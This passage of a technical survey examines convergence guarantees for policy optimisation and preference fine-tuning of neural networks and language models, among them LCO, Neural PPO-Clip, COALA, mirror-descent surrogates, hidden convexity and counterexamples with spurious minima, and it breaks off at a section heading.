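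Recent theory covers a wider range of networks but reaches a weaker conclusion. Qi's bounds relate the gradient to the distance from the lowest loss, but for non-convex objectives they include a slack term, so a zero gradient shows only that the loss is within that slack of its minimum. For the two-weight network, the slack must be at least ½ in any region containing the origin and a minimiser, and ½ is the whole loss at the saddle. Qi reports results consistent with the theory from experiments with convolutional, residual and Transformer networks on six image and text datasets. But Qi conjectures that finding the tightest smoothness bound for a complex network is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. The theory therefore gives no usable number for a large language model.

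### Logits Convex Optimization

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* applies the linear approximation to reinforcement learning. Its method, Logits Convex Optimization (LCO), turns each policy update into a fitting problem. The target logits are

z*(s,a) = z_old(s,a) + A(s,a)/β

and their softmax is π*, the optimal policy under a KL penalty towards the old policy. Take a token with probability 0.5 and advantage −1, and suppose that β = 1 and all other tokens have advantage zero. The target probability is then 0.27.

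The method has three versions, each with its own loss:

- LCO-MSE averages (z − z*)² over the vocabulary.
- LCO-LCH averages log cosh(z − z*), which is close to half the squared error when the error is small and grows linearly when it is large. Outliers therefore have less influence.
- LCO-KLD uses the divergence KL(π*‖π).

All three are convex in the logits. The first two also penalise equal shifts of all the logits, even though such shifts do not change the policy. For example, shifting every logit by 1 from its target gives an LCO-MSE of 1 instead of 0.

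The target requires an advantage for every token in the vocabulary. By default, the method uses the log-ratio between a model trained with DPO and its reference model as the advantage. It can also use the estimated advantage of the sampled token and set the others to zero. The convergence theory takes these values as given, so it does not show that the target is a good policy.

Assumption 4.1 of the paper is that the linear approximation holds between the current weights θ and nearby weights θ* whose loss is almost minimal. Proposition 4.3 then states that

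∇_θL·(θ − θ*) ≈ ∇_zL·(z_θ − z_θ*) ≥ 0

so the negative gradient does not point away from θ*. To see how much depends on the assumption, let e = z_θ* − z_θ − J(θ* − θ) be the error of the linear approximation. The chain rule and convexity in the logits give

∇_θL·(θ − θ*) ≥ L(z_θ) − L(z_θ*) + ∇_zL·e

If e is zero and θ* has the lower loss, the right-hand side is positive, but a nonzero e can make the last term outweigh the difference in loss. In the two-weight network at (0.1, 0.1), with the minimiser θ* = (−1, −1), the difference in loss is 0.49 and the last term is −1.20, which is why the negative gradient there points away from θ*.

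The paper concludes that gradient descent will not get stuck at stationary points that are not global minima. This is correct for a linear network, but Assumption 4.1 removes the network's non-linearity, which is the only possible source of such points when the loss is convex in the logits.

The paper also proves a convergence rate. After K steps of gradient descent,

L(z_K) − L* ≤ Mλ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/(2K)

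where λ is the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ and M bounds the curvature of the loss in the logits. M is 1 for LCO-KLD, 2 divided by the vocabulary size for LCO-MSE, and half of that for LCO-LCH. The proof covers plain gradient descent with step size 1/(Mλ), and both the Jacobian and the target must stay fixed from the first step to the last. In real training the target changes as the old policy and the advantages are updated. The rate therefore applies to fitting one target and does not bound the reward after many rounds.

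Under the same assumption, LCO-MSE fits a linear model by least squares, so it satisfies the PL condition with μ proportional to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of JJᵀ. The excess loss then shrinks by a constant factor per step instead of in proportion to 1/K, which is a stronger result, although the factor may be very close to 1.

One of the paper's results does not need a linear network. For LCO-KLD it proves

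‖∇_θL‖ ≤ σ√(2L)

where σ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian at the current weights. As the policy approaches its target, the gradient must shrink unless σ grows. PPO has no comparable bound. This is the most secure part of the case for LCO's stability, but it limits only the size of the gradient and does not show that training reaches the target.

### Neural PPO-Clip

Huang and colleagues prove convergence for the true objective, expected reward, rather than for fitting a single target. Their algorithm, Neural PPO-Clip, uses the two-layer network described above. The policy is a softmax of the network's output divided by a temperature. Each round has three steps:

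1. A second network of the same type estimates action values by temporal-difference learning, which fits each estimate to the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation.
2. In each sampled situation, K steps of entropic mirror descent lower PPO's clipped loss directly in the probabilities. Each step multiplies every probability by exp(−η × gradient) and rescales them to sum to one.
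3. The policy network learns the resulting logits by squared-error regression, and a projection keeps its weights within a fixed distance of their starting values.

The problem in step 2 is convex because the clipped loss is convex in the probabilities. Until an action reaches the clip, each mirror-descent step adds ηA to its logit. After K steps without clipping, the target is the old logit plus KηA, which is LCO's target with β = 1/(Kη). The remaining non-convexity is in the regressions, which are tractable because the networks are nearly linear.

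With η = 1/√T, the theorem bounds the gap between the best of the policies from T rounds and the optimal policy by a constant divided by √T. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. The constant grows with K² and with the logarithm of the number of actions. The clip range ε affects the constant but not the rate. The bound may not hold for the last policy.

This conclusion rests on strong assumptions. The linearised network must be able to represent the action values of every policy exactly. Inputs must rarely fall close to the points where neurons switch on or off. The situations that the optimal policy visits must come up often enough under the policies that collect the data. The networks must be wide enough, and the regressions must run long enough, to keep the fitting errors small.

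Fine-tuning a language model differs from this setup in almost every respect. It starts from a pre-trained transformer and usually has no projection. PPO updates the weights directly with gradient steps on the clipped loss instead of solving for probabilities first. The regression in step 3 samples actions uniformly, which for a language model would require reliable advantage estimates for random tokens, most of which make no sense in context.

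A newer proof by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, covers ReLU networks of any depth in tasks where the agent sees only part of the situation. The network estimates action values, and its hidden layers start at random and stay close to their starting values. The total shortfall from the optimal policy then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, apart from errors due to the network and the agent's limited memory. However, only the value estimator is a neural network. An explicit formula updates the policy's probabilities, so the proof does not address how a policy's loss depends on its weights.

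### Exact convex reformulations

A different approach keeps the non-linear network but describes it with other variables. Add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the two-weight example, so that the loss becomes

½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + (c/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

For a given product u = w₁w₂, the smallest possible value of w₁² + w₂² is 2|u|, when the two weights are equal in size. The problem therefore has the same minimum as

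½(u − 1)² + c|u|

which is convex in u. With c = 0.1 the solution is u = 0.9, which the network reaches with both weights at about 0.95. The convex version has no saddle at u = 0. Gradient descent on w₁ and w₂ still has one at the origin, so the reformulation gives a guarantee for solving the problem in u but not for ordinary training.

Ergen and Pilanci's *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) builds on their earlier result for two-layer ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron with weights v is on for some training examples and off for others. Let X be the matrix with one training example per row, and let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example where the neuron is on. The neuron's outputs are then DXv, which is linear in v. The vectors v that produce this pattern form the convex set (2D − I)Xv ≥ 0.

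The convex program has a pair of weight vectors for each possible pattern, one for neurons that raise the output and one for neurons that lower it. It constrains each vector to produce its assigned pattern and penalises the vector's length. The program's minimum equals that of the original problem if the network is wide enough, and having one more neuron than training examples is always enough.

The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can be of order r(n/r)^r for n examples when the data matrix has rank r. For 59,045 examples with 4,096 features and full rank, this number has more than 4,000 digits. Ergen and Pilanci extend the method to sums of three-layer networks, but the number of variables is then proportional to the product of the pattern counts for the two hidden layers. The solution time is polynomial in the number of examples and features only if the width is fixed. Neither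 result covers the attention layers of a transformer.

### COALA

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, avoid the attention layers by freezing the language model. Their method, COALA, trains a small two-layer ReLU network, or head, on the model's final hidden state, which for Llama-3.1-8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

In the first phase, COALA trains the head to distinguish preferred from rejected responses by solving the convex program above with a squared-error loss. Since listing every activation pattern is impossible, it samples a subset. Feng and Pilanci cite earlier work showing that sampling leaves the minimum unchanged under mild conditions and has a negligible effect otherwise. The solver is a version of the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits the problem into easier subproblems. After K iterations,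 the error of the averaged iterates is of order 1/K.

The second phase freezes the head's first layer and trains only its output weights w, using the loss

log(1 + exp(−βy w·h(x) + γ))

where h(x) is the output of the first layer, y is +1 or −1, and γ is an offset. The score w·h(x) is exactly linear in w, so the loss is convex in the trained weights without any approximation. Accelerated gradient descent converges on it at a rate of 1/k² after k steps, provided that a minimiser exists. Stanford University's *COALA* (2026), the project's web page, notes that in practice the second phase uses AdamW, a different optimiser that this theorem does not cover.

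The head influences the text only during generation. The frozen model proposes at most 50 next tokens, and the head scores the text that each would produce. Every five tokens, these scores adjust the model's probabilities before it samples. The convergence guarantee therefore applies to a classifier of responses and not to the policy that writes them. The convex problem also does not determine generation settings such as the strength of the adjustment.

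On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against those of a reference model, COALA had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, though its lead was less than 0.6 percentage points in three of them. COALA used 17.6% as much computation as DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset of tutoring conversations. COALA did less well on other tests. On MT-Bench, also scored by a language model, Mistral-7B trained on the same tutoring data scored 6.9 with COALA and 8.1 after supervised fine-tuning alone.

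In a blind survey, 107 people chose among responses from four methods. They preferred COALA's on 39.1% of tutoring questions and DPO's on 28.8%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. For film reviews, the figures were 42.7% and 24.8%, and the intervals did not overlap.

Feng and Pilanci also report that COALA's margins rose steadily while DPO's were noisy, and they attribute the difference to convexity. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because DPO trained low-rank updates throughout the language model, whereas COALA's second phase trained one layer of a small head. The published configuration for the competing methods also lists the same learning rate, 2×10⁻⁴, for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Feng and Pilanci note that DPO normally needs a rate about ten times smaller, so this setting may explain some of the noise.

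The frozen features limit how well even a globally optimal head can perform. With Llama-3.1-8B, the first phase classified 90.4% of film-review responses correctly but only 57.7% of those in UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, where guessing would get about 50%. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that freezing the model can prevent it from learning deep changes in meaning. They expect the method to perform poorly when the features lack the information needed to tell responses apart, as in subtle creative writing, or when the task requires a different way of generating text.

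### How close fine-tuning is to linear

COALA is linear in its output weights by design, but LCO's theory requires the whole language model to stay nearly linear during fine-tuning. To test this, *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* measures how far PPO moved the weights of Qwen3-4B from their values after supervised fine-tuning. The distance, divided by the length of the starting weight vector, was 0.98×10⁻⁴ after 1,000 steps and 4.23×10⁻⁴ after 4,000.

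The linear theory predicts such small changes. In the two-layer network above, the starting weights have a total length of about √m, and moving them a distance of about 1 is enough to change the output by about 1. With a million neurons, that is a relative change of one part in a thousand.

But a small relative change in the weights does not imply linearity, as the paper acknowledges. If the two-weight network had a third weight, fixed at 10,000 and with no effect on the output, moving the other two from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1) would be a relative change of only 1.3×10⁻⁴. The output would rise from 0.01 to 1, while the linear approximation would predict 0.19.

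The measurements also stop at 4,000 steps, so they miss the most important period, after about 6,000 steps, when the gradients in the paper's unstable PPO run began to oscillate. The weights were moving faster by the end. They moved 1.8×10⁻⁴ between steps 3,000 and 4,000, compared with 0.3×10⁻⁴ between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The measurements also come from PPO rather than LCO.

COALA's results are indirect evidence that some preference tasks need little change to a model's features. They do not show that full fine-tuning is linear, because a linearised version of the whole network could change far more than one output layer can. The LCO paper does not report a direct test of linearity, which would compare the logits after training with those the linear approximation predicts from the starting weights.

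LCO's guarantee for a single target requires the network to be linear in its weights only over the distance the weights move while fitting that target. This assumption is much more plausible than linearity over a whole run, because it allows the Jacobian to change from one target to the next. A guarantee for the whole run would also require a proof that the successive targets lead to a good policy.

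## Proofs for methods that solve a sequence of surrogates

Other proofs place almost no restriction on the network. In each round of training, the algorithms they analyze first take a step in output space, where the mathematics is simple, to get a target policy. An inner loop of gradient steps then trains the network until it roughly matches the target. Logits Convex Optimization and Neural PPO-Clip also work this way, but their guarantees rely on a nearly linear network. Without that assumption, a proof has to either reach a weaker conclusion or assume that the inner loop succeeds.

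### Functional mirror ascent

Vaswani, Bachem and colleagues (2022), in *A general class of surrogate functions for stable and efficient reinforcement learning*, prove that the return never falls from one round to the next, whatever the network, if two step sizes are small enough. Their method, functional mirror ascent, treats the policy's probabilities or logits as the variable. Suppose that a round starts from weights θ_old, with policy π_old and return J(π_old). The inner loop then increases the surrogate

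ℓ(θ) = J(π_old) + ∇J(π_old)·(π_θ − π_old) − (1/η) D(π_θ, π_old)

The first two terms are the linear approximation of the return around π_old. The last term penalizes moving away from π_old. η is the step size in output space. D is a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function φ and its linear approximation at π_old. If φ is half the squared length, D is half the squared distance. If the variable is the probabilities and φ is the negative entropy, D is KL(π_θ‖π_old).

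The return minus the surrogate equals the gap between J + φ/η and its linear approximation at π_old. A smooth function is convex exactly when it is never below any of its linear approximations, so the surrogate is a lower bound on the return for every π_old exactly when J + φ/η is convex in the policy. The return itself need not be convex, because φ/η cancels any downward curvature in J when η is small enough. For example, in the two-step task with return p₁p₂, the curvature of the return is −1 in the worst direction. If the penalty is half the squared distance, φ/η adds curvature 1/η in every direction, so the surrogate is a lower bound whenever η ≤ 1.

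If the inner loop ends at weights θ_new where the surrogate is at least as high as at the start, then

J(π_new) ≥ ℓ(θ_new) ≥ ℓ(θ_old) = J(π_old)

Gradient ascent achieves this with any number of inner steps, provided that its step size is at most 1/M, where M bounds the curvature of the surrogate in the weights. The proof assumes nothing about the network except that M exists. M grows as η shrinks, because the penalty has a factor of 1/η, so keeping steps small in output space also requires small steps in the weights.

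The return may stop rising even if it never falls. At θ_old the penalty has zero gradient, so the surrogate and the return have the same gradient with respect to the weights. With inner steps of size 1/M, the first step alone raises the surrogate by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2M). For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). After T rounds, the smallest squared gradient norm is therefore at most 2M/((1−γ)T), which tends to zero as T grows. This is convergence only in the weakest sense, to a stationary point, where plain gradient ascent on the return can also stop.

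The two-weight network z = w₁w₂ shows why the inner loop matters. Suppose both weights start at zero and the target output is 0.1. Setting w₁ = w₂ = √0.1 ≈ 0.32 would match the target exactly, but gradient steps on the surrogate never leave the starting point because the gradient there is zero. An exact solver would find a solution, but no efficient exact solver is known for large networks.

### How small the steps must be

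When the policy is a list of probabilities and φ is the negative entropy, Vaswani and colleagues give the sufficient condition

η ≤ (1−γ)³/(2γ|A|)

where |A| is the number of actions. With γ = 0.99 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is about 10⁻¹¹. If every situation had its own free probabilities, each round would multiply the probability of an action by exp(ηQ) and rescale, where Q is the expected return after taking that action. Q is at most 100 here, so the log-odds between two actions could change by at most 10⁻⁹ per round. A change of 1 would take a billion rounds.

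Using logits as the variable gives a far better limit, η ≤ 1−γ, which does not depend on the number of actions. Here φ is log Σ exp z, the divergence is KL(π_old‖π_θ), and the surrogate becomes, up to a constant,

E[(A(s,a) + 1/η) log(π_θ(a|s)/π_old(a|s))]

where the average is over situations and actions from the old policy. The proof applies the inequality ρ ≥ 1 + log ρ to the probability ratio of a whole sequence of decisions. The logarithm turns the product of ratios that makes the return non-convex into a sum over single steps. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.01. If each situation has free logits, one round multiplies an action's probability by 1 + ηA, so the probability can at most double.

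This surrogate is a weighted log-likelihood. The advantages average to zero in each situation, so the weights average to 1/η, and the corresponding loss is convex in the logits for every η. For η ≤ 1−γ, each weight is also non-negative, so the loss on every sample is convex. The proof of improvement uses only the lower bound and the inner step size, not this convexity.

Both limits are conservative. Vaswani and colleagues tested the methods with exact action values on CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The limits on η were 1.4×10⁻⁶ with probabilities and 9.9×10⁻⁴ with logits. At these limits the return rose steadily but slowly, and the best tuned values of η were much larger. Language-model training often uses γ = 1, for which both limits are zero. The guarantee also assumes exact values of Q or A, whereas real training estimates them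 from samples.

Solving the inner problem more aggressively did not always help. When a line search chose the inner step sizes, some steps were as large as 1,000, and none of the methods with a penalty reached the best policy on CliffWorld. Vaswani and colleagues attribute this failure to the methods converging early to a locally optimal policy. These tests used a separate logit for every situation and action, so a network's non-linearity cannot explain the result.

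### Hidden convexity

Reaching the best policy requires more structure than a lower bound provides. In *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*, Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025) study losses of the form F(θ) = H(c(θ)), where H is convex and c is an invertible map whose possible values form a convex set. They also assume that c is not too flat, meaning that for some fixed μ_c > 0, changing c by a distance d never requires moving θ by more than d/μ_c.

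The two-step task fits this description except where p₁ = 0. Let u₁ = p₁ be how often the policy is right at the first step and u₂ = p₁p₂ how often it is right at both. The return is u₂, which is linear in the new variables, and the possible pairs (u₁, u₂) fill the triangle 0 ≤ u₂ ≤ u₁ ≤ 1. When p₁ is positive, u₁ and u₂ determine p₁ and p₂. The same change of variables, from action probabilities to the frequencies of situations and actions, reveals the hidden convexity of reinforcement learning problems more generally.

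*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) sets out the argument that rules out bad stationary points.

 

Start at weights θ, let θ* be a minimiser, and let θ_t be the weights for which c is a fraction t of the way from c(θ) to c(θ*). Such weights exist because the values of c form a convex set and c is invertible. Convexity of H then gives, as *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* shows,

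F(θ_t) ≤ (1−t)F(θ) + tF(θ*)

The distance from θ to θ_t is at most t‖c(θ) − c(θ*)‖/μ_c. Dividing the fall in the loss by this distance and letting t shrink to zero gives a lower bound on the gradient:

‖∇F(θ)‖ ≥ μ_c (F(θ) − F(θ*))/‖c(θ) − c(θ*)‖

The gradient can therefore be zero only at a global minimum. For smooth unconstrained problems, gradient descent comes within ε of the minimum after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. Fatkhullin and colleagues use a more elaborate algorithm to obtain the same dependence on ε, up to logarithmic factors, for some constrained problems.

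The theorem relies mainly on the condition on μ_c. In the two-step task, the gradient of p₁p₂ is (p₂, p₁), which is zero when both probabilities are zero, although the return there is the worst possible. The map c is flat in one direction at that point, so the theorem does not apply. The two-weight network fails the condition in the same way at the origin, and its map is not invertible, since (1,1) and (−1,−1) give the same output. For a neural policy, c includes the network, so μ_c > 0 is an assumption about the network's Jacobian.

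Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, describe this as the main weakness of the theory, because the Jacobian of a real network can become nearly singular during training. For games between two players that each use a two-layer network, they replace the assumption with conditions a designer can check. With random Gaussian starting weights and smooth activations, they bound the total distance the weights travel and show that the Jacobian stays well conditioned over that distance. Training then converges to an equilibrium with high probability.

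The proof requires the number of neurons to grow like n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. For 100,000 examples with 4,096 inputs each, that is about 2×10¹¹ neurons before constants and logarithmic factors. The argument resembles the one for linearised networks and also relies on the weights staying near their random initial values.

### The α-descent condition

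D'Orazio and colleagues ask how accurate the inner loop has to be. Let z_old = g(θ_old) be the network's current outputs. For an ordinary loss f, the target is z_old − η∇f(z_old), one gradient step from the current outputs. The surrogate is half the squared distance from the network's outputs to that target. If the inner loop minimised this surrogate exactly, the outputs would follow projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest outputs that the network can produce.

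Exact minimisation is unrealistic, so the α-descent condition requires only that each inner loop remove a fixed share of the excess surrogate loss:

ℓ(θ_new) − ℓ* ≤ α²(ℓ(θ_old) − ℓ*)

Here ℓ* is the lowest surrogate loss the network can reach, and α is between 0 and 1. The condition does not depend on which optimiser runs the inner loop.

The theory replaces ∇f with a more general vector field F, so it covers problems, such as games, that do not minimise any single loss. It assumes that F is L-Lipschitz and μ-strongly monotone, which for an ordinary loss means that the curvature in the outputs lies between μ and L. If α is below μ/L and η is small enough, the outputs approach the solution at a linear rate, meaning that the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round. If L is ten times μ, then with α = 0.05 and the step size that the theorem suggests, every inner loop must remove 99.75%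 of the excess loss, and the squared distance to the solution then falls by at least 0.2% per round.

This requirement on α is not an artefact of the proof. Consider the game in which one player chooses x to minimise ½x² + xy − ½y² and the other chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0, and here μ = 1 and L = √2, so the theorem needs α below 1/√2. From a point (x, y), the target is

(x − η(x+y), y − η(y−x))

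Suppose that the inner loop always ends at (x − ηy, y + ηx). This point is η√(x²+y²) from the target, and the starting point was √2 times as far away. The inner loop therefore halves the excess loss in every round, so α is exactly 1/√2. But the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1 + η² each round, so the players spiral outwards for every positive η.

An ordinary loss does not have this problem. If the network can produce every possible output, any α below 1 is enough for convergence when η is small enough, because the error in the step is shorter than the step itself and cannot reverse the direction of descent. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO minimise ordinary losses, but methods that train two models against each other do not. The linear rate still does not apply to cross-entropy or DPO's loss, because their curvature tends to zero, so no positive μ exists.

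### What the inner loop cannot fix

The theorem also assumes that the reachable outputs form a convex set. This holds if the model is linear in its weights or can fit any outputs on the training data. A language model with fewer weights than training logits meets neither condition. Suppose, for example, that a network with one weight w gives the outputs w and w² on two training examples, and that the loss is half the squared distance to (0.5, 3). The reachable outputs form a parabola, which is not a convex set. The loss has a global minimum of 0.70 near w = 1.63 and a local minimum of 2.28 near w = −1.53. If η is small, projected gradient descent that starts at the local minimum stays there, even with a perfect inner loop, because each step's target is slightly off the parabola and the nearest reachable point is the one where the step began.

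D'Orazio and colleagues have no general guarantee that the inner loop succeeds. As evidence that the condition holds in practice, they note that large networks can fit even random labels. The condition is also hard to check during training because ℓ* is usually unknown. Treating ℓ* as zero gives a usable test only for a network that can nearly match its targets.

One way to guarantee progress is to assume that the singular values of the network's Jacobian stay between two positive limits. The surrogate then satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, so enough gradient steps achieve any chosen α. But D'Orazio and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks, these limits imply an unbounded set of outputs. The assumption therefore can't hold when the outputs are softmax probabilities, which are bounded. An earlier analysis contradicted itself by assuming both the limits and a bounded set of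 outputs.

If the algorithm estimates F from samples, the proof needs the stricter assumption that the network can produce any outputs. Even then, it shows convergence only to a region around the solution, whose size depends on the step size and the noise in the estimates.

The experiments concern value estimation, where a network predicts the return of a fixed policy. Its target depends on its own prediction for the next situation, so the problem does not reduce to minimising one fixed loss. The standard algorithm, TD(0), takes one gradient step on each surrogate. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, taking several steps per surrogate gave lower prediction errors over 20 runs, with less data and less computing time. About 50 steps per surrogate was a good compromise. In a small two-player game, however, 10 steps per surrogate converged in fewer rounds than 100, although 100 steps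 reduced each surrogate loss further. These results support taking several steps per surrogate, but the networks had only two layers and the robot experiments did not train a policy.

### Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning

The methods above use a linear approximation of the objective in output space, while Deshmukh and colleagues keep more of its structure. As a function of the log-ratios y, the return is a difference of two convex functions, J⁺ − J⁻, and their algorithm maximises this difference within a limited distance of the old policy. The objective can cover any number of consecutive decisions, from one, which gives the usual one-step surrogate, to the whole episode, which gives the exact change in return.

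Each inner round replaces J⁺ with its linear approximation at the current log-ratios. A convex function is never below its linear approximation, so the resulting surrogate is a concave lower bound that equals the true objective at the current log-ratios. Maximising this bound is a convex problem, and any increase in the bound from its value at that point also increases the objective.

The policy is hard to keep valid because the log-ratios whose probabilities sum to one form a curved surface. The textbook approach splits the surface's equation into two inequalities and linearises one of them, but then the current point is the only solution, so the policy can never change. The algorithm instead moves within the tangent plane at the current point and then rescales the probabilities. For two equally likely actions, a move of y = (0.1, −0.1) makes the probabilities sum to 1.005, and rescaling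 subtracts about 0.005 from each log-ratio. Halving the move cuts this correction to about a quarter, so a quadratic penalty on the size of the move can ensure that the improvement outweighs the correction.

For tabular policies, which have a separate probability for each action in each situation, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the inner rounds never worsen the objective. The smallest squared move in R rounds is at most a constant divided by R. Any limit point is stationary if the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent at that point. The proof does not show that a limit point is the best policy within the allowed distance, and finding the global optimum of a difference of convex functions is NP-hard in general.

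A second theorem covers the sequence of policies when the objective spans the whole episode. After N policy updates, the gap to the optimal return is at most

(1−κ)ᴺ × (initial gap) + (b + e)/κ

where κ is between 0 and 1, b comes from keeping every action's probability above a minimum, and e is the largest amount by which any inner solution falls short of the global optimum of its subproblem. If κ = 0.01, an inner error of 0.001 can leave a gap of 0.1. The first theorem gives no bound on e. The non-convex problem therefore remains in the inner loop even without a neural network.

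Neither theorem covers the practical algorithm, as Deshmukh and colleagues state. The algorithm estimates the objective from samples, clips the log-ratios, and rescales the probabilities only once, after the last inner round. It then fits the network to the resulting target by maximum likelihood. This fit is a second non-convex problem, since it is non-convex in the network's weights. Either the rescaling or the fit may undo an improvement in the inner objective.

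### Policy mirror descent with neural networks

Functional mirror ascent on probabilities is a form of policy mirror descent, in which every round maximises a linear approximation of the return minus a divergence from the old policy. The theory is strong for tabular policies and favours large steps. If the steps are large enough to make the divergence term negligible, the gap to the optimal value is multiplied by about γ each round. Chelu and Precup (2024), in *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent*, improve this factor to γ² by looking one update ahead. With γ = 0.99, halving the gap then takes about 35 rounds instead of 69. Their version for parametrised policies takes a fixed number of gradient steps on each surrogate, and they leave its guarantees for general networks to future work.

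These results treat every situation separately, which a network cannot do because it uses the same weights for all of them. *One-Step Flow Policy Mirror Descent* (2025) trains a flow model, which turns random noise into an action, to match the exact mirror-descent target. The derivation of its training loss also assumes that the optimisation is independent for each situation, but with shared weights, a step that improves the match in one situation can worsen it in another.

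Earlier proofs for parametrised policies usually assume closure, meaning that the network can represent something close to the exact update in every round. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, replace closure with a weaker condition called variational gradient dominance, under which a policy can be far from the best in its class only if some other policy in the class offers a clear first-order improvement. They give a small example in which the error bounds from the older theorems exceed the largest possible cost, while their own theorem guarantees convergence to the best policy in the class. After k rounds, the main error term is proportional to k^(−2/3) with a squared-distance penalty and k^(−2/7) with a KL penalty.

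One of the two requirements of their theorem that matter for neural networks is that the class of policies must be convex, so averaging the probabilities of two policies must give another policy in the class. Even the class of softmax policies with one weight can violate this. Suppose there are two situations with two actions each, and the logit differences are w and 2w. Setting w to 0 and 2 gives first-action probabilities of (0.50, 0.50) and (0.88, 0.98), which average to (0.69, 0.74). The only weight that gives 0.69 in the first situation gives 0.83 in the second, not 0.74.

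The inner loop must also come within some error ε of the best surrogate value in the class. In the KL version, the bound multiplies √ε by a factor that includes |A|²/(1−γ)³ and grows with the number of rounds. For 50,000 actions and γ = 0.99, |A|²/(1−γ)³ is 2.5×10¹⁵, although the total cost of a policy cannot exceed 100. The inner loop would have to be accurate to about 10⁻³¹ for the bound to be useful at that scale. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) avoids the inner error by defining each mirror-descent update as the exact minimiser within the class, which a neural network can only approximate.

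## Counterexamples where a convex loss fails to give convergence

Most of the proofs so far assume that gradient descent gets close to the surrogate's minimum and that doing so gives a good policy, but a convex loss guarantees neither. Even with only one trainable weight, gradient descent can stop at a bad point or take steps that are too large, the minimum can lie infinitely far away, and the minimiser can be the wrong policy.

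### Units that never switch on

Suppose a single ReLU unit with output max(0, wx) is trained on the input x = 1 with a target of 1. The loss ½(max(0, w) − 1)² is convex in the output. If training starts at w = −1, the output is 0 and small changes in w leave it at 0, so its derivative with respect to w is zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −1, but multiplying it by zero gives a zero gradient for w. Gradient descent therefore never changes w, although w = 1 would reduce the loss from ½ to 0.

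This is worse than the saddle in the two-weight network, where a small nudge usually lets gradient descent escape. Every negative w has the same loss, so every negative w is a spurious minimum, meaning a local minimum whose loss is above the global minimum. More training examples do not help if their inputs are all positive. If the starting weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all runs fail.

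Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, prove that Kawaguchi's result that networks with linear activations have no spurious minima does not extend to non-linear networks, contrary to some researchers' hopes. One of their theorems covers fully connected networks of any depth and width that have a single output and at least one layer whose activation function has a flat segment, as ReLU does. If the target is not constant and the loss is differentiable, with a non-zero derivative unless the network matches the target, such networks always have spurious minima. In a network with m weights, these minima form a set of dimension at least m − 1.

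One can construct these bad local minima by choosing weights that keep every unit of one layer inside the flat segment of its activation function for all inputs. The network's output is then the same for every input, and small changes to the weights can only change that constant. If the output is already the best constant, no small change reduces the loss. Other weights do better, because wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function (the universal approximation theorem). A second theorem covers activations with a sloping straight segment, such as leaky ReLU, where the network can get stuck at the best straight-line fit. Neither theorem applies to GELU and SiLU, which have no exactly straight segment.

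These theorems do not show that training reaches such points. Any trained network whose output depends on its input has avoided the constant minima. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found minima that gradient descent reaches. Their network sums the outputs of n ReLU units. A network of the same kind with k units generates the targets, so zero loss is possible whenever n is at least k. The inputs are Gaussian and the units have no biases, so every unit with non-zero weights is active on half of the inputs. These minima therefore have a different cause from the single stuck unit above.

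Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero, the curvature was positive in every direction and the loss was still well above zero. They then used a Taylor expansion, with computer arithmetic that controls rounding errors, to prove that a true local minimum was nearby. This proved that spurious minima exist for every n = k from 6 to 20. They also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes up to 20. With n = k it often got stuck, and more often as the networks grew. With one extra unit it got stuck much less often, and with two or more it never did. But they proved that spurious minima still exist for several sizes with one extra unit, such as k = 10 and n = 11.

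Extra width also makes it more likely that some units start switched off. Suppose a unit computes max(0, wx + b) for inputs between 0 and 1, where w and b are independent standard Gaussians. The unit is off for every input if b and w + b are both negative, which has probability 3/8. With 20 such units, the chance that at least one is off for every input is above 99.99%. In the first hidden layer, a unit that is off for every input gets no gradient and stays off.

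*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) proves that, for fully connected ReLU networks with squared loss, the probability that training misses the global minimum tends to one as the first layer becomes wider or the network deeper. This holds for plain stochastic gradient descent and for Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses. Training misses the minimum because some units stay inactive when they could have reduced the loss further. The theorem requires the best achievable loss to be above zero, so it excludes networks that can fit their training data exactly. It also keeps the number of inputs fixed as the network grows, and with many inputs a random unit is much less likely to be inactive for all of them.

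Do and colleagues stress that training may still succeed, because the final loss may be only slightly above the minimum. Over-parameterisation leaves points where training can get stuck, but it can make those with high loss hard to reach from a random start.

### Steps that are too large

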